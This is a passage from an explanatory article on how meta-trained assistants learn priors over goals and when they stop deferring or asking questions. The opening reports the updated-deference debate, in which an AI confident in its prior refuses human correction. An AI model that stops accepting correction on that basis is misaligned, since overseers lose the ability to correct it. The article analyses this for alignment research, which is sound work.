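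Once the AI has learned everything it can under its prior, it learns nothing new from a person's objection, so it no longer has a reason to defer. Yudkowsky points out that this can happen while the AI is still uncertain. It stops asking when it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of gathering it, and then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, replies that the real problem is a wrong prior. If the prior includes the true goal and the AI's other beliefs are accurate, people would get nearly 100 instead of 60, so the AI would be right to refuse. If the prior excludes the true goal, the same plan might be worth nothing to them. A commenter answers that many researchers want AI systems that accept correction precisely because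 they expect the prior to be wrong, in which case the AI's uncertainty does not ensure that it will accept correction.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone can write a good enough prior. A long list of goals isn't sufficient, because the AI also needs to know how people with each goal behave, including the mistakes they make. The Astral Codex Ten article describes a day spent writing and rewriting it, and asks whether an AI would infer from this a preference for writing and deleting articles. In Milli and colleagues' work, adding superfluous features to the model did no lasting harm, but the broader model still included the true goal and described the person's mistakes correctly. A broad prior gives an assistant more to learn, and so more reason to defer early on, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will learn the right goal.

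### Assistants that learn to infer goals

The results so far concern hand-built agents. A meta-trained assistant would instead learn its prior over goals from its training episodes. If those episodes contained only the two goals in the asking example, and each question carried a penalty of 0.1, the best policy in training would also stop asking at about 99% confidence. This would be reasonable during training, because an assistant that was 99.6% sure would be right 99.6% of the time. Tests on the same two goals would therefore not reveal a problem.

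In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained something close to a meta-learned assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft. Each training episode had a different house as its goal, which the assistant could not see. A neural network learned to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and a search algorithm used these predictions to plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for the researchers to list by hand.

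In tests with a simulated person and new houses, the assistant reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. It also learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height. The new houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, so these results show that the assistant can accept correction about familiar kinds of goal, but not how it would respond to someone who wanted to build something very different from a house.

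Researchers are also training language models to handle uncertainty about what a user wants. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Edwards and Schuster on coding agents that ask for clarification when they are uncertain about incomplete instructions. This safeguard relies on the agent being uncertain when it is wrong. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to copy a Bayesian teacher that chooses informative questions. In its word-guessing game, the teacher assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary and commits to an answer once one word is probable enough. A model that copied the teacher perfectly would also copy this stopping rule, which assumes that the answer is in the vocabulary.

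A model can make good recommendations even if its uncertainty is wrong. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that a language model trained to infer a user's preferences can make the same choices as a Bayesian without doing Bayesian computation internally, because many different beliefs lead to the same choice. An assistant that is 60% sure of a user's goal and one that is 99.6% sure may recommend the same action, but if a mistake loses 10 points and asking a question loses 0.1, only the less certain assistant has a reason to ask.

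## What can designers change before deployment?

The designers of a meta-trained network decide which tasks to generate, how often to generate each kind, and what to reward. For example, an assistant that stops asking questions at 99% confidence learned that rule from its training episodes, and different episodes could have taught it a different rule. The designers' choices can make a network safer or more accurate on unfamiliar tasks, but they usually also make it perform somewhat worse on familiar ones.

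### What a broader prior costs

If a prior excludes too much, designers can train on more kinds of task, but this lowers the prior probability of the original ones because probabilities sum to one. Suppose training uses 16 kinds of task equally often, and each observation gives a third of a bit of evidence for the true task against any other. The rule of thumb divides log(1/prior) by the evidence per observation, so the learner needs 4 bits, or 12 observations, to recognise the task. If the designers train on 1,024 kinds equally often, it needs 10 bits, or 30 observations. Recognising one of the original 16 kinds then takes two and a half times as many observations, even if users never bring any others.

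The designers can avoid most of this drawback by giving the new tasks a small share of the training episodes. If the original 16 kinds keep 90% of the episodes, recognising one of them takes only about half an observation more than before. Recognising one of the 1,008 new kinds then takes about 40 observations, whereas before no amount of evidence was enough.

New tasks slow the learner down more when they closely resemble old ones. As with the fair coin and the 51% coin, though, the delay matters mainly when the learner has to identify the task.

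When a task consists of unknown numbers, the log-loss added by broadening the prior depends on how designers broaden it. Suppose each number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A normal prior ten times as wide adds at most 2.6 bits per number to the average total log-loss, or 21 bits for a task with eight numbers. The heavy-tailed t-distribution from the earlier example, which has the same variance as the original prior, adds at most 0.14 bits per number, or about 1.1 bits for the same task. Both make distant values far more probable than the original prior does. An exact Bayesian learner can therefore be ready for extreme tasks with little added log-loss, but a trained network also has to learn how to handle them.

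### Heavy tails need many training tasks

Azizian and Hasan describe a trade-off between two kinds of error. Their task-selection theorem supports the rule of thumb and favours heavy tails because they give distant tasks more prior density. The theorem assumes that the prior density at the true task is positive. In a more general version that allows zero density there, the error no longer shrinks to zero as examples accumulate.

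Their other theorem concerns generalisation, meaning the gap between a network's loss on its training sequences and its loss on new ones. The bound on this gap falls with the square root of the number of training tasks, and it is looser for heavy-tailed priors. If the bound may fail with a small probability δ, it contains the factor

(1/δ)^(1/q),

where q is the highest whole-number power of a task's size that has a finite average. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, q is 2, so if δ is one in 10,000 the factor is 100. With ten degrees of freedom, q is 9 and the factor is 2.8. Other parts of the bound also depend on q, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect. A likely reason for it is that in a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme tasks can dominate the average loss.

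Having too few training tasks does more harm when successive observations depend on each other. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers to predict random processes in which past values influence later ones. When they cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500, the error on familiar tasks tripled for the process with the longest memory and barely changed for the one with the shortest.

Designers who generate their own tasks, as the makers of PFNs do, can largely avoid this problem by drawing new tasks at every training step. The problem is more serious for designers who depend on a fixed collection of real data. They can give rare tasks more weight in the loss instead of collecting more of them, but when Azizian and Hasan tried this, it helped only slightly, and mainly on tasks far from the centre.

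The experiments leave some doubt about why heavy tails help. The regression tasks had eight coefficients, and each context had 64 examples with noise of standard deviation 0.5. With that much data, the prior hardly affects exact inference. Even if a coefficient were five standard deviations from the centre, a normal prior would shift the estimate by only about 0.02. Consistent with this, the ridge-regression baseline had the same error however far the tasks shifted, while the transformers gained less from longer contexts as the shift grew. The transformers may have trained on too few distant tasks, and heavy tails supply more of them. But a wider normal distribution does too, and in another test it worsened performance on familiar tasks without improving it on shifted ones. Azizian and Hasan acknowledge that they measured prediction error, not the posterior, so their evidence for the proposed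 mechanism is indirect.

### Tasks that vary in the wrong directions

A training distribution can be broad in some respects and narrow in others. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) study what happens when training tasks vary mostly in some directions and test tasks vary mostly in others. They derive the exact average error for linear regression with linear attention, a simplified transformer layer, when the number of coefficients is large.

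The formula is simplest when training supplies unlimited tasks and data. The network makes a rough estimate of the coefficients from the examples, then multiplies the estimate in each direction by

g = λ / (λ + σ).

Here λ is the variance of the training tasks in that direction. The noise in the rough estimate, σ, equals the label noise ρ plus the average training variance, divided by the number of examples per coefficient, α. The network therefore trusts the examples more in directions where training tasks varied more. If the test tasks have variance v in a given direction and average variance v̄, the error is

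ρ + average over directions of [v(1 − g)² + g²(ρ + v̄)/α].

The first term in the brackets is the loss from shrinking real differences between tasks, and the second is the noise that remains.

Suppose the labels have no noise and there are two examples per coefficient. In one training distribution, half the directions have a variance of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, which gives g = 0.78 and g = 0.29. In another, every direction has a variance of 1. The table shows the errors on two sets of test tasks, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

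| Training variances | Test variances 1.8 and 0.2 | Test variances swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1 in every direction | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The even distribution raises the error on the first set of test tasks by about a quarter but halves the error if the variances are reversed.

Training fixes the first network's values of g, so with the variances swapped, even unlimited examples at test time would lower its error only from 0.64 to 0.46. An exact Bayesian learner would rely less on its prior as examples accumulated, and its error would fall to zero. A full transformer trained on contexts of many lengths could learn to do the same, but linear attention cannot. If the training tasks didn't vary at all in some direction, g would be zero there and the network would ignore all evidence about that direction.

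Letey and colleagues find that when the number of training tasks is limited, adding more can raise the error on test tasks that vary mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little. The added tasks presumably help the network learn the training distribution more accurately, but that distribution doesn't match the test tasks.

They also find that training on the test distribution isn't always best. A network trained on few distinct tasks can do better if those tasks vary in fewer directions than the test tasks do, because it then learns the important directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and concentrating the tasks in too few directions increases the error. The result agrees with Azizian and Hasan's finding that heavy tails lose their advantage when training tasks are scarce.

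To see whether the theory applies beyond linear attention, Letey and colleagues trained a small two-layer nonlinear transformer and tested it on many task distributions. Their measure of misalignment ranked the distributions by error almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). A much simpler measure, which multiplies the test variances by the inverse of the training variances, reached 0.96. A designer who wants only a rough warning could use the simpler measure if someone can estimate how the test tasks will vary.

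### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Designers may know what kind of task to expect but not how hard it will be. In regression, difficulty depends partly on how smooth the hidden function is, because a few examples reveal more about a function that changes gradually. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study transformers trained on a mixture of smoothness levels. They prove that a large enough transformer with enough training data learns each new function at the best possible rate for its smoothness, without being told how smooth it is.

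For a function of d inputs with smoothness β, the error after n examples falls in proportion to

n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

With five inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes about 180 times as many examples at smoothness 2, but only about 42 times as many at smoothness 4. Even a method that knew the distribution of test tasks could not achieve a faster rate. Not knowing the level adds little to an exact Bayesian learner's total log-loss, at most 2 bits if the mixture has four equally common levels.

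The guarantee also covers test tasks that occur in different proportions from those in training. Ma and colleagues bound the network's error, beyond the noise that no predictor could remove, by

4R √[(1 + χ²) × E] + 2B.

R is a limit on the size of the function's values, and E is the network's average excess error over the exact Bayesian predictor on the training distribution. B is the error of the exact predictor itself on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the test distribution is from the prior. For a list of separate tasks,

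1 + χ² = Σ (test probability)² / (prior probability).

If every user brings the same task, and that task made up one in a million training episodes, the sum is a million. The network's excess training error must then be a million times smaller to keep the first part of the bound as small as it would be without any shift. An exact Bayesian learner would need only about 20 bits of extra evidence to recognise this task, so a task's rarity can matter far more to the guarantee for a trained network than to exact inference.

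The theorem covers all test distributions whose divergence from the prior is below a chosen finite limit. These can include tasks with low prior probability, but if users bring a task with a prior probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply. Ma and colleagues state this assumption, and suggest that further training may still help when test tasks lie outside the prior's support. Under a continuous prior, any single task has probability zero, so the guarantee applies only to the average over a spread of tasks.

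The divergence can grow quickly with the number of shifted coefficients. In their simulations, they drew certain coefficients of each function uniformly between −1 and 1 for training, and between 0 and 1 for testing. This shift doubles 1 + χ² for each coefficient, so ten would raise it to 1,024. The transformer's error nevertheless stayed close to its error without the shift. If the test coefficients came from between 0 and 2 instead, the divergence would be infinite, because training included no values above 1.

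The transformer in these simulations had 24 layers and trained on about 115 million sequences. According to the theorem, network size and the amount of training data should both grow with the shift a designer wants to cover, but it doesn't give the amounts needed. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the training data, which gradient descent may not do.

### Making agents cautious about risk

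Designers can also change what an agent learns to value. A Bayes-optimal agent from ordinary meta-training maximises its expected reward, so it is indifferent between receiving nothing and taking an even bet to win or lose $1. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) change the training to make agents sensitive to risk, where the agent knows the odds, or to ambiguity, where it doesn't.

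To produce sensitivity to risk, they leave the loss alone and change the data. After each action in training, the environment tilts the odds of each possible outcome according to the agent's own estimate of its value:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × estimated value).

A negative β makes bad outcomes more common in training than they are in reality. With β = −1, the even bet wins only 12% of the time, so the agent learns to avoid it. When β is near zero, the agent values each action at approximately its average reward plus β times the reward's variance, so a negative β lowers the value it gives to unpredictable actions and a positive β makes it seek them.

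Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with urns of ten marbles, in which green marbles were worth 1, red −1 and white 0. Agents trained with β = −1 usually chose an urn containing only white marbles over a mixed one, and agents trained with higher values of β chose the mixed urn more often. Agents trained with β = 0 were close to neutral.

In effect, this method deliberately gives the agent a wrong, overly cautious prior. This can limit losses when the agent misjudges how often things go wrong, but it also makes the agent pass up good bets on familiar tasks and does not help it recognise unfamiliar ones.

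### Making agents notice what they don't know

Ambiguity means doubt about the model itself. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed payment of zero or draw a blue marble whose value it doesn't know. A Bayesian agent that considers −1, 0 and 1 equally likely is indifferent. An ambiguity-averse agent can keep three priors, one for each value, and judge the draw by the worst of them, so it takes the guaranteed payment. The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people behave somewhat like this. They prefer to bet on an urn with known odds whichever of two colours wins. A single prior can't explain this preference, because a prior that made the unknown urn worse for one colour would make it better for the other.

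A frozen network's posterior cannot show that every task its prior allows is wrong, so Grau-Moya and colleagues use disagreement between networks as a warning sign. They train 20 agents separately on urns of red, green and white marbles, starting each from different random weights. The agents assign similar values to the choices on familiar urns, because training rewards the same answers in every agent, but they tend to disagree on unfamiliar urns, where nothing in training determines their answers.

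They then freeze these agents and train another to make the final decision. In the urn tests, it receives the average and spread of the 20 agents' value estimates, but not the contents of the urns. Its training includes blue marbles, which the 20 agents have never seen. It learns to treat disagreement among the 20 agents as a bad sign if blue marbles are worth −1 and as a good sign if they are worth 1 or more.

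At test time the researchers introduced yellow marbles, which were new to every agent. The 20 agents disagreed more when an urn contained more yellow marbles. Final decision-makers that had trained with harmful blue marbles avoided urns with many yellow ones, while those that had trained with valuable blue marbles chose them. In a grid world where agents collected marbles, the same training determined how many new grey marbles they picked up. The cautious agent also collected slightly fewer of the green marbles it had learned were good, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

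Tempering weakens all evidence equally, whereas this approach changes the agent's behaviour only when something looks unfamiliar. A designer could train the agent to stop or ask a person in such cases. But the designer must supply examples of unfamiliar things during training, and the agent will treat anything new like those examples. If the blue marbles in training were harmful, a cautious agent, like the gambler who never pulls lever B, may never learn that the yellow ones it meets later are valuable.

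Grau-Moya and colleagues also note a problem with letting the final decision-maker see the situation directly. It could then be cautious in some settings and bold in others, but it might learn to ignore the 20 agents and so have no warning when something new appeared. They leave this problem to future work.

Their tests used marbles of a new colour, so the unfamiliar part of the task was visible in a single observation. But a new rule can produce familiar observations. For example, 20 networks trained on the one-third and two-thirds coins would have learned nearly the same forecasts for the first few dozen flips of a fair coin, so they would agree with one another, often with great confidence, even though all of them were wrong.
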